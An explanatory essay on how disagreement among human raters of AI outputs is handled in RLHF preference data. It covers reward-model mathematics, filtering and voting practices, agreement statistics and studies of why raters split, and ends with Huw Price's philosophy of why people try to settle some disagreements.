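# When Disagreement Among Raters of AI Outputs Should Be Resolved and When It Can Stand

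## How raters' judgments become preference data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A developer pays people to choose the best of two or more answers to the same request, then adjusts the model so that it is more likely to give answers like the chosen ones. These people are called raters, though research papers more often call them annotators or labelers. The records of their choices are called preference data.

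Raters often disagree. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the raters for OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early and influential model trained on human feedback, agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Choosing at random between two outputs would produce 50% agreement. A developer who ships one model to everybody has to decide how to handle the other 27%, and the right approach presumably depends on whether the raters disagree about a fact, such as a date, or about whether the model should answer at all.

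Training for tasks such as mathematics or competitive programming can do without raters, because a developer can check the answers by rule. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, point out that the pace or plot of a story can't be checked this way, so human feedback still matters there. Preference data are therefore most useful where there is no answer key, which is a reason to expect raters to disagree. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported significant disagreement even between labelers who understood the task in much the same way and were trying to be consistent.

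### From the rater's screen to the trained model

For InstructGPT, raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier, simpler OpenAI project in which raters compared two summaries of a Reddit post. Raters first wrote down what they took each summary to mean, without having seen the post. Then they compared the two and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better, but the training formula used only which summary they preferred.

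*Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice* (Zhao, 2026), a set of university lecture slides, describes what has become the de facto standard format for preference data: a prompt, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" answer, with no ties or degrees of preference. The format has no place to record another rater's disagreement.

The next step is the reward model, a language model that puts out a single number, a score *r*, for a prompt and an answer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that is much older than language models:

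$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(*r* of the chosen answer − *r* of the rejected one), summed over all pairs.

Suppose 100 raters judge one pair, and 60 choose A while 40 choose B. If *d* is A's score minus B's, the fitted scores minimise −60 ln σ(*d*) − 40 ln(1 − σ(*d*)). The minimum is where σ(*d*) = 0.6, so *d* = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. The votes determine only the gap between the scores, so scores of 0.405 and 0 fit exactly as well as scores of 10.405 and 10.

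The last step is to train the language model itself. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the model's policy (the probabilities of giving each possible answer to a prompt) towards answers with higher scores. A penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point limits this shift. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that if the developer makes the penalty weak, even a small gap in scores can move a lot of probability towards the higher-scoring answer. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers.

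### Where the disagreement goes

In the worked case, the 40 dissenting raters keep the gap small, at 0.405. Many other splits are lost before they can affect the gap.

Hiring removes some disagreement among raters. Ouyang and colleagues chose their roughly 40 contractors partly by how often a candidate agreed with the researchers, and Stiennon and colleagues kept only raters who passed a threshold for speed and agreement with the team. Such screening is reasonable because some raters are careless, but it also excludes careful people who see things differently.

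To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues also usually collected one label per comparison, so that they could cover more comparisons. With only one label, a pair that would divide raters looks the same in the data as a pair on which everyone would agree. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports new judgments on preference data that originally had one annotator per item, and the new raters disagreed about three-quarters as much as they would have by chance.

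When several raters judge the same pair, the standard step is to train on the majority vote. Suppose again that 60% of all raters prefer A. Three random raters will return a majority for A about 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648) and a majority for B otherwise. Either way, the file contains one label and no record of any disagreement. Over many such pairs, the reward model trains on a 65 to 35 split instead of 60 to 40, and the fitted gap grows from 0.405 to about 0.61. Larger panels widen the gap further.

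Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common label of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This is an improvement if the goal is to match the researchers' judgment, but it doesn't show that the outvoted raters were mistaken.

A stricter practice is to remove contested judgments. For HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five raters scored each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The team kept the three scores closest to each other, dropped the pair if those three lay more than 2 points apart, and otherwise averaged them and rounded. If five raters give −2, −2, −1, +2 and +3, the rule keeps the first three, whose average rounds to −2. The pair then goes into training as a clear win for the first answer, although two of the five raters preferred the second, one of them strongly. Scores of −1, +1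 and +1 average out to a tie after rounding, and the team did not train the reward model on ties. Wang and colleagues chose the cut-off because a wide spread suggests either an overly subjective task or raters who missed something, but the rule does not distinguish between these two very different problems.

Removing disagreement from the data is popular, but the evidence that it improves reward models is mixed. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, judged from initial explorations that high agreement was crucial for training. Stiennon and colleagues found that their attempts at filtering generally hurt the reward model's accuracy. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still worth keeping, and leaving out raters with poor agreement did not help. These results do not flatly contradict each other, because Stiennon and colleagues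 filtered single labels, while Wang, Dong and colleagues filtered items on which raters were split.

Any remaining disagreement then goes into the pooled data. The usual reward model gives each answer one score and treats raters as interchangeable. Its scores therefore can't distinguish 60 people who would always choose A and 40 who would always choose B from 100 people who waver and each pick A six times in ten. Either group can produce a gap of 0.405 between the scores for A and B.

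Halpern and colleagues show that this pooling amounts to a voting rule. Under ideal conditions, with unlimited comparisons and a free choice of score for every answer, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random rater prefers the answer to a random alternative. Taking majority votes first, a step that looks like data cleaning, changes the rule to Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins.

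Real reward models may not preserve even the small gap. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained some reward models on majority labels and others on every individual label, then tested them on held-out pairs. The two responses' scores were about as far apart on pairs that had split the raters as on pairs where they agreed, even when the models were trained on every label. A plausible reason is that the 0.405 calculation assumes many votes on the pair being scored, whereas a reward model in use has to estimate the scores from other pairs.

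### What agreement statistics measure

Researchers usually report disagreement as a single number for a whole dataset. The best known is Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

*P*ₒ is the observed share of agreement, and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two raters who agree on 73% of pairs, where chance would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.46. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of raters and can handle missing judgments.

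James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, lists unclear instructions, too little training and a subjective task as possible causes of a low agreement score, and each needs a different remedy. Kappa can also be low when little is wrong, because it corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If two raters agree on 90% of items and each uses both labels equally often, kappa is 0.80. If each instead marks 90% of items "safe", the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.44, because chance alone would produce 82% agreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which uses language models as the judges, reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha for this reason, since one label often dominates in safety work.

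A high kappa also needs careful interpretation. In HelpSteer2, kappa for helpfulness ratings began at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified its guidelines, kept only the three closest ratings and dropped raters who often disagreed with others. Removing roughly another 10% of samples raised it to 0.791. The filtering removed about half of all the ratings collected. Zhang and colleagues restored the discarded ratings, inferred from the ratings which answer each rater preferred, and got 0.389. That figure measures agreement on preferences and the others measure agreement on ratings, so they are not strictly comparable, but 0.791 seems to reflect the filtering as well as the raters.

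### Three responses to a split

A developer who finds that raters disagree can resolve the disagreement, average it or leave it open.

Averaging combines conflicting judgments into one label or score without settling who is right. Majority votes over a dataset, mean ratings and pooled reward models all do this. Leaving a disagreement open means keeping the conflicting judgments, either in the data or in the model's behaviour. NVIDIA kept them in the data when it added the individual ratings to HelpSteer2. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (the German word means an end in itself), Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) call for other developers to do the same. A model can keep a disagreement open in its behaviour by setting out two views side by side.

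"Resolve" has two senses that are often confused. In one sense, the raters come to agree. The researchers on the summarisation project agreed about 73% of the time overall, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. In the other sense, someone decides what the model will do without persuading the raters to agree. Ouyang and colleagues faced this decision when users made potentially harmful requests, where helpfulness conflicted with harmlessness. They prioritised helpfulness during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

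Courts resolve cases in the second sense. As Xu and colleagues observe, a divided court issues a binding ruling by majority and formally records the dissents, so it can decide what to do while its judges still disagree about what is right. The majority's vote is binding because the court's rules make it so. A majority vote in a dataset only fills in a label, and quite possibly nobody has asked whether the model should do what most of three contractors preferred.

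Deleting a contested pair is different from all of these responses. It removes the judgments, but users will keep sending similar prompts, and the model will answer them however it learned to from the rest of the data.

### Four test comparisons

Four comparisons are useful for testing any view about when to resolve disagreement and when to let it stand. Two of them closely resemble comparisons in real preference data. Zhang and colleagues found that raters split over a 356-word and a 53-word answer on whether gold or silver makes the better gift necklace, and over whether a model should refuse to help design a video game about overthrowing the US government. If raters split 60 to 40 on each of the four comparisons, the Bradley-Terry gap is 0.405 in every case.

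- The date comparison: a user asks when an event took place, and the two answers state different dates.
- The length comparison: one answer is short and the other long, and they are equally accurate.
- The dose comparison: a user asks for the maximum safe dose of a common medicine. One response answers the question and the other is a refusal.
- The abortion comparison: a user asks about the morality of abortion. One answer takes a side and the other does not.

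## Why raters disagree

Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer the longer of two answers and 40 percent prefer the shorter one. Some of the 40 percent may have clicked the wrong button, thought the rubric (the written instructions for raters) rewarded brevity, or pictured a user in a hurry. Others may simply like short answers. Their votes look the same whatever the reason. One way to tell the causes apart is to ask what would end the disagreement. A second look would correct a wrong click, and a clearer rubric would help raters who were guessing what the developer wanted, but neither would change anyone's taste.

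### Slips and inattention

A slip is a judgment the rater would take back on a second look. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on labelling toxic online comments, classifies misclicks and carelessness as random error. It traces the other causes of disagreement to the raters, the comments or the instructions.

Researchers can catch some inattentive raters with an attention check. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recruited 86 people to judge whether various questions called for a subjective or value-based answer, and gave each person one extra question as a check. They discarded the answers of the six people who failed it. This kind of check won't catch a careful rater's one wrong click, or a non-attitude, which is an answer from an attentive person who has no preference.

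Random slips distort the results less than shortcuts do. If the split is the usual 60 to 40 for A and one click in ten is random, A's share falls to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.59, and the fitted Bradley-Terry gap falls from 0.405 to 0.364. If instead one rater in ten always picks the longer answer without reading, and A is longer, A's share rises to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.64 and the gap rises to 0.575.

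Zhang, Guo and colleagues describe raters of toxic comments who save time by scanning for swear words. These raters flag harmless swearing and miss insults that contain no swear words. Automated toxicity detectors make the same mistake, and one labeled "She looks like a horse" harmless. But some raters sincerely think swearing is toxic in itself, and their labels look just like those of someone who is rushing.

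### Rubrics, prompts and words

When a rubric is unclear, raters have to work out what the developer wants. According to Zhang, Guo and colleagues, instructions on crowdsourcing sites commonly list only the permitted labels. Longer rubrics have gaps too. For example, a rubric may not cover comments that quote a hateful remark in order to criticise it. Some raters mark such a comment as toxic because it contains toxic text, and others don't because its writer is objecting to that text. Adding a sentence to the rubric about which label to use would settle the disagreement.

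Raters may also be unsure what their labels are for. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. People were less willing to say that an outfit broke the dress code than that it had the features the code prohibited. Presumably they were thinking of the person who would get in trouble. Raters of AI answers also usually have to guess what consequences their labels will have.

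A more detailed rubric isn't always better. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a research team that classified television programmes by their violence and worked hard to get high agreement. The team succeeded, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a result few viewers would accept. A strict enough rubric can make raters agree by stopping them from using the judgment that the researchers wanted to measure.

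Raters can also disagree because the user's prompt is ambiguous or underspecified. *Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang and colleagues, gives the example of a user who wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer described the server's virtues in the first person. The other printed a database command line and waited for input. Both readings are reasonable, and only the user knows which one was right, so no rubric can settle the question. The developer can still tell raters to favour answers that ask for clarification.

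Raters can also read the same word differently without noticing. In the dose comparison, one rater may take "helpful" to mean giving users what they ask for, and another, leaving them better off. The word seems clear to both, so neither has reason to ask for clarification. Fleisig and colleagues mention that people labelling images have differed over whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird.

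In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists scored 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. One of the eight scales, "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", covered how clear an answer was about the limits of an AI system. Psychiatrist C gave high marks only to answers that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, while Psychiatrist A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

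A more exact rubric would bring these scores together, whichever standard it used, but the two psychiatrists would probably still disagree about what an AI system owes its users. A split in scores can therefore have two causes, and fixing the rubric removes only one.

### Taste, expertise and values

Raters differ in taste when they like different things and neither thinks the other ought to like the same thing. In MultiPref, a preference dataset, one user asked for a refried bean recipe in the style of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". Raters disagreed about which of two nonsense recipes was better, and it's hard to imagine what information would change their minds.

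Raters sometimes disagree because one has expertise that another lacks. Zhang, Guo and colleagues cite a study in which amateurs were more likely than experts to label posts as hate speech. Preference data contain harder cases, such as a question from HelpSteer2 about finding a generator of a group of integers modulo *n*. A rater who doesn't know the mathematics can compare the tone and layout of two answers, but is unlikely to spot a wrong method.

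Raters can have relevant knowledge without a formal qualification. Fleisig and colleagues point out that a member of a community may know what a phrase means there when the other raters don't. This person's label is statistically biased because it is far from the average. But if most raters misunderstood the phrase, this label is the one to believe, and a majority vote discards it.

Experts also disagree with each other. In a 90-minute training session, the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study went through the scales and discussed practice ratings. They then rated answers alone, without knowing which of four language models had written each one. Only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected differences between the answers. The rest was disagreement between raters and measurement error. On a five-point scale, psychiatrist A's mean score was 4.19 and psychiatrist C's was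 3.64. A gave the higher score in 52% of their comparisons, C did in 15%, and they tied in the rest. If they had shared a standard and made only random mistakes, each would have scored higher about equally often.

The exception to this pattern is the two scales for potential harm, where C gave the highest scores of the three. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that C saw more danger in the answers, but they also describe 5 as the best score on every scale, which would mean C saw less danger.

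A steady half-point gap could also mean only that A is a generous marker. This would not affect preference data, because adding half a point to both of A's scores leaves the winner the same. But the interviews that followed the scoring suggest that the raters used different frameworks, or settled ways of judging a case. A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed those that could not. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, so B failed a safe answer if it was cold enough to make someone close the chat. C stressed that advice which suits one cultural community might be completely wrong for another. All three frameworks are respectable in psychiatry, and more training in the facts of suicide risk might not bring the raters any closer. Answers related to suicide produced some of the widest disagreement, with a mean absolute deviation of 0.60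 points, compared with 0.46 for answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

This is good evidence that qualified people can differ in a patterned way, but three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such patterns are. Each also scored every answer only once, so Jafari and colleagues couldn't check how consistent each psychiatrist's own scores were.

Differences of value concern what people, or AI systems, ought to do. In MultiPref, a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer was that physical discipline isn't acceptable, and the other was a list of methods. A rater who objects to hitting animals is likely to think that no user should get the list, which is a stronger position than disliking a recipe. Part of the disagreement may still be factual, if raters differ on whether physical discipline works.

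Researchers often look to raters' backgrounds to explain differences in their values. In one study that Zhang, Guo and colleagues cite, people from 50 countries scored the same social media comments, and nationality significantly affected how hateful they found the comments. But background explains only part of the variation. Fleisig and colleagues report that race helped predict raters' judgments of hate speech in one study, while gender and education did not. Whether a rater considered toxic content a problem was a very useful predictor.

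### What splits real preference data

*Diverging Preferences* is the most direct attempt to find out which of these causes matter for preference data. Zhang and colleagues analyzed the individual votes behind two existing datasets.

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. For each pair, four raters chose a winner or a tie and marked whether the winner was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer's helpfulness separately on a scale from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from these scores, counting a gap of 1 between the two answers as a slight preference and a gap of 2 or more as a significant one.

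The paper counts a pair of answers as diverging if its raters preferred different answers, unless every rater's preference was slight or a tie. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did. The paper's summary figure of "over 30%" pools the two datasets, which together have 3,900 plus 2,880 diverging pairs out of 22,000, or about 31%. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who thought it significantly better.

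To find out why raters disagreed, the team read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes in four classes. Three of the researchers then separately coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, assigning each pair every cause that seemed to apply. They agreed only moderately. Their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which they set up to credit partial overlap, was 0.68 and 0.62.

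| Class | Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
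| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in the answers | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to well over 100% because the causes overlap. Length is the most common cause in both datasets, so the length comparison is a typical case. Refusals are a frequent cause in MultiPref, which includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests, but are rare in HelpSteer2. The mix of causes evidently depends on which prompts a developer collects.

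In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from raters' individual preferences rather than their errors. They found that factors such as length, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements. Xu and colleagues restate this as fewer than 25% of the cases being pure annotation error, but that figure isn't in *Diverging Preferences* and doesn't follow from the 75%. The "errors" in the table are mistakes in the models' answers, which raters may overlook or weigh differently, and the table has no category for raters' own mistakes. A pair of answers can also be counted as a disagreement over length even if one of its raters chose at random.

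The method makes it hard to estimate how much disagreement comes from slips. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the answers and did not ask the raters. They also coded only pairs that had split the raters. Two answers to the same prompt nearly always differ in length or layout, so someone looking for an explanation will usually find one. It would help to know how often pairs that raters agreed on differ in the same ways. The study makes it implausible that carelessness explains most disagreement, since so many of the splits make sense on reading, but how much it does explain is still unknown.

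### The same pairs in another format

Coding each pair by its cause assumes that the disagreement comes from the pair itself and would recur if the developer asked in another way. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this by having the same people label the same material twice. They took 720 prompts, each with two answers, from a dataset published by Anthropic. The 33 raters were students on a postgraduate computer science course, and two of them judged each prompt. In one format, the students rated each answer from 1 to 5. In the other, at a different time, they picked the better answer and marked how much better it was. The instructions asked about "quality" and left the word undefined to allow for personal interpretations.

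Raters agreed about as much overall when they rated outputs as when they compared them. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that treats near misses as partial agreement, was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. But they disagreed on different prompts in the two formats. The size of the gap between two raters in one format correlated only weakly (0.2) with the size of their gap in the other. The most disputed items in the two formats had an overlap of 0.25, where 1 would mean they were identical.

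Individual students weren't very consistent either. A student's preferences in the two formats matched 60% of the time, about as often as the preferences of two different students who compared the same answers (59%).

Dsouza and Kovatchev probably go too far in concluding that disagreement depends more on task design than on individual items. With only two raters per prompt, one odd answer can make an item look disputed, so a low correlation is partly what we would expect by chance. The students also never repeated a format, so a change of mind between sessions can't be distinguished from an effect of the format. Asking each student the same question twice would have separated the two.

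To see whether the choice of rater mattered, Dsouza and Kovatchev also had language models of up to 8 billion parameters label the pairs. The models mostly agreed with each other more than the students did, and the items they disagreed on were almost never the ones the students disagreed on (an overlap below 0.07). This comparison is between people and fairly small models, so it doesn't show how different groups of people would compare.

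Even with these reservations, the study suggests that whether a pair is "contested" is not a fixed property of the pair. MultiPref's 39% reflects its 189 raters and the form they filled in, as well as its prompts.

### Sorting noise from signal

Many researchers now divide disagreement into noise and signal. Kraus and Kroll define noise as unwanted variation that hides an item's true label, and signal as disagreement that arises because raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experiences. They think noise should be resolved and signal preserved, and they distinguish the two by how subjective the task is. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is noise. Identifying sexist language has no single right answer, so they expect mostly signal, though they accept that raters also make mistakes on subjective tasks. Xu and colleagues similarly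 distinguish annotation errors from legitimate variation, which they argue should not be eliminated.

This is sound advice about slips. Nobody loses anything when a developer discards a misclick, and raters who found the rubric confusing will usually welcome a better one. The advice also works for the date comparison, because the developer can look up the date.

The distinction between genuine disagreement and error is harder to apply to actual votes. Fleisig and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning practitioners could not tell minority opinions from noise, and Zhang, Guo and colleagues admit that separating wanted from unwanted disagreement is not straightforward. Fleisig and colleagues recommend control items on which no one could reasonably disagree, because these test a rater's attention without penalising unusual opinions. Such items can show that a rater is generally attentive,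 but not whether that rater's lone vote on the abortion comparison was a conviction or a slip.

Even perfect sorting would leave the developer with a decision to make, as Kraus and Kroll's case study illustrates. A technology company had to choose between two filters that would keep controversial questions away from a workplace chatbot. The filters often disagreed, and 988 of 7,795 test questions tripped only the stricter one. Kraus and Kroll showed 50 of the disputed questions to the 80 people who had passed the attention check, and they also disagreed a good deal, with an alpha of 0.21. By Kraus and Kroll's account this was a subjective task, so much of the disagreement should have been signal. Kraus and Kroll averaged the answers to each question, found that most questions leaned towards "subjective or value-based", and recommended the stricter filter.

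Somebody had to choose because the company was building a product that needed one filter. Classifying the disagreement as signal didn't show which choice was right. The survey didn't quite cover that choice either, because someone can think that a question calls for a value judgment and still want the chatbot to answer it.

The same gap appears in the test comparisons. Attentive raters who understand the task may sincerely disagree about length, dose and abortion, so all three splits can be signal. A developer can respond to the split over length by letting users choose how long their answers are. The developer can just as easily keep both sides' votes on the dose comparison in the dataset, but when a user asks for the maximum dose, the model will either give a number or not.

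Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence of how often the most divisive prompts are of this second kind. They trained a reward model to predict the whole spread of raters' scores for an answer instead of a single score. The model was modestly good at detecting disagreement. On HelpSteer2, about 65% of the time, it ranked a pair of answers that sharply divided raters as more divisive than a pair they agreed on, compared with 50% for guessing. They then used it to rank the prompts in WildBench, a set of real user requests on which one language model grades the answers of others, and checked by hand the 50 it ranked most divisive. In 21, the split was over whether to comply or refuse, and another 8 were underspecified.

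The grading model rated the complying answer higher in all 21 cases. A developer who uses those grades to choose between models is in effect favoring compliance over refusal, even if no one at the company has discussed it.

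## Why people try to settle some disagreements and not others

Two people who disagree about whether a bridge will bear a loaded cart will usually argue about it or go and look at the beams. If they disagree about whether a stew is delicious, they will probably say so and carry on eating. They may be equally sincere and attentive in both cases, so calling one disagreement genuine and the other noise doesn't explain why they behave differently. Huw Price, a philosopher who has worked on this question since the 1980s, thinks whether people try to settle a disagreement depends on whether the same belief would serve both of them well.

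### Three norms of assertion

In *Facts and the Function of Truth* (1988), Price asked what use the concept of truth is to people, instead of the traditional question of what truth is. He wanted to explain truth the way we explain money, by what people do with it rather than by a property called value inside banknotes.

P. F. Strawson had already suggested that calling a statement true is mainly a way of endorsing it, like saying "amen". Price objected that endorsing a question or command would often be useful too, yet nobody calls a question true. He concluded that "true" and "false" must serve a purpose for statements that they wouldn't serve for questions. He proposed that they work as "verbal carrots and sticks". People dislike being told that what they said is false, so they have a reason to defend their statements, and to make sure beforehand that they can.

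In papers from 1998 and 2003, Price separated this job from two others. Tom Kaspers (2023), in *The Practical Bearings of Truth as Correspondence*, explains the result, which is a list of three norms, or rules that speakers hold each other to when they assert something:

- Sincerity: assert only what you believe.
- Justification: assert only what you have good evidence for.
- Truth: assert only what is true. If two speakers contradict each other, at least one has broken this rule, even if both are sincere and have good evidence.

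Suppose a driver says a bridge will hold because it held yesterday, and doesn't know that a beam cracked overnight. He is sincere and his evidence is good, but he is still wrong. Someone who disagrees with him will think he is wrong even before finding out about the beam. For Price, the essence of the truth norm is that people assume anyone who disagrees with them is at fault, whether or not they can locate the mistake.

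To find out what the truth norm adds, Price imagined a community that has only the other two norms. Its members make "merely opinionated assertions", or MOAs, so he called them the Mo'ans. They criticise each other for lying and for speaking without evidence. But when two Mo'ans have each looked into a matter properly and reached opposite conclusions, they don't try to settle the disagreement, just as we wouldn't if one of us preferred tea and the other coffee. English speakers can choose to do much the same. *On the Road with Rorty, Davidson, and Ramberg* (Price, 2026) gives the example of one person saying "My own opinion is that P" and another replying "Mine is that not-P".

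A Mo'an with good evidence for a claim has no reason to check whether others agree. Price says that expecting him to check would be like telling a student who got full marks in an exam that he would have done better if his answers had matched other students'.

### Why arguing might pay

Kaspers points out that it would be circular to say the Mo'ans have a reason to adopt the truth norm because it would give them more true beliefs, since they don't value truth. Price has to show instead that arguing would get them more of what they already want, such as food, safety and intact carts. He also accepts that truth and success go together only in the long run. A false belief sometimes leads to a good result, and many beliefs never affect what anyone does.

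His explanation rests on what he calls the Same Boat Property. A kind of mental state has this property if the actions it typically leads to are either useful to nearly everyone in the community or harmful to nearly everyone. If a belief of this kind is good for one of us to have, it is good for all of us.

If six of a village's ten carters wrongly believe that a bridge will hold their carts, each of the six could lose a cart, whatever his tastes or plans. An argument that convinces everyone the bridge is too weak would save those six carts, and the other four carters would lose nothing.

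Suppose that six of the ten like the stew at the inn and four do not. If they all act on their own opinions, nobody has a bad meal. If they all decide the stew is delicious and order it, four people eat something they dislike. If they all decide it's bad and skip it, six miss a dinner they would have enjoyed. Liking a dish doesn't have the Same Boat Property, because no single view of the stew would suit everybody.

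People who want different things can still share an interest in having accurate beliefs. Price imagines two people heading for the same kitchen. One hopes to find a certain man and believes he is there, while the other hopes to avoid him and believes he isn't. They do the same thing, but one of them will be disappointed, and an accurate belief would have helped either of them. For Price, the example also shows why people have to respond to what others believe and can't simply wait for their actions to clash.

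His argument for the truth norm can be set out as follows:

1. Many beliefs have the Same Boat Property.
2. When two people hold conflicting beliefs of this kind, at least one of them probably has a belief that will serve them badly.
3. Arguing improves such beliefs more often than it makes them worse, because people reconsider their reasons and pool their evidence.
4. It is generally in each person's interest to take part.
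5. People are more likely to argue if they treat disagreement itself as a sign that somebody is at fault.
6. So a community with the truth norm will tend to do better than one without it.

It is hard to deny that many beliefs about bridges, weather or poisonous plants have the Same Boat Property. Price doesn't offer a precise test for it, though, and doubts that anyone could make the notion much more precise. He treats the claim that many beliefs have the property as a hypothesis supported partly by the theory that depends on it. That support is weak, and the everyday examples do more to make the claim believable.

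Price says only that conflicting beliefs *tend* to leave somebody worse off, partly because people who seem to contradict each other may mean different things by their words. This was partly true of the psychiatrists who gave such different marks for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers". They would have needed to notice this before they could usefully argue about whose marks were correct.

The claim that arguing does more good than harm is the weakest of the six. Price says only that it seems reasonable to assume, and he concedes that a dispute can leave both sides with worse beliefs. Suppose six of the ten carters are right about the bridge, and that arguing always ends with all ten holding the same view. If they settle on the right view with probability *p*, then on average 10*p* carters will be right afterwards, which is an improvement only if *p* is above 0.6. A village might easily manage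 that if it follows its best evidence, but it might not if it follows its loudest carter. Price's case therefore depends on how people argue, and it doesn't support pressing for agreement by any means that works.

Self-interest also complicates this explanation. A merchant who knows that the bridge is sound may make more money if his rivals think it isn't, even though the correct belief would be useful to each of them. Price admits that individual interests often don't favour cooperation, but he answers that language is already a cooperative activity and that people can stay out of a dispute when it doesn't suit them. This is fair, but it means that people don't always share what they know, even when the same belief would be useful to all of them.

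### Agreement for its own sake

Price denies that agreement is valuable in itself. He contrasts his account with that of Brian Ellis, another philosopher who tried to explain truth by its function. Ellis thought that people need shared beliefs and values to cooperate, and that calling claims true or false helps them develop these. Price accepts that cooperation often requires agreement, but doubts that this explains why people argue. If all that mattered was for everyone to think alike, deferring to a leader would be much easier. Arguing makes sense if it also gives individuals better beliefs to act on, including when they act alone.

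Deferring to others can also be a sensible way to improve one's beliefs. In Price's example, bats should trust hawks about what can be seen, and hawks should trust bats about what can be heard. Arguing among equals is most useful where the community has no experts. So people may need to settle a disagreement without needing to debate it. Two people who give different dates for a battle can look up the right one, and it would be strange for them to vote on it.

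### Rorty's reply

Richard Rorty, the American pragmatist philosopher, thought the third norm was unnecessary. Pragmatists hold that a distinction that makes no difference to practice should make no difference to philosophy. Rorty believed that the only way to find out whether a belief is true is to find out whether it is justified, so aiming for truth adds nothing to aiming for justification. According to Knowles (2026), he regarded attempts to reduce truth to justification or usefulness as futile, but still denied that truth was a norm or goal of inquiry.

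Price offered the Mo'ans as his counterexample. They have justification without the truth norm, and their conversations are nothing like ours.

In comments written in 2005 and published in 2010, Rorty replied that there could be no such people. If some creatures never tried to correct one another, an observer would have no reason to interpret their noises as assertions. He argued that language can't develop far without "social cooperation on projects of shared interest". He also argued that nobody can justify a claim by their own standards without knowing what it is to justify it by other people's. If he was right, the habit of correcting each other comes with ordinary cooperation and with justification itself, and we don't need a separate norm of truth to explain it.

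Price answered that this objection supported his view. If a community without the truth norm would have nothing we could recognise as assertion, then the norm makes an enormous difference to practice, and the example of the Mo'ans shows this even if they couldn't exist.

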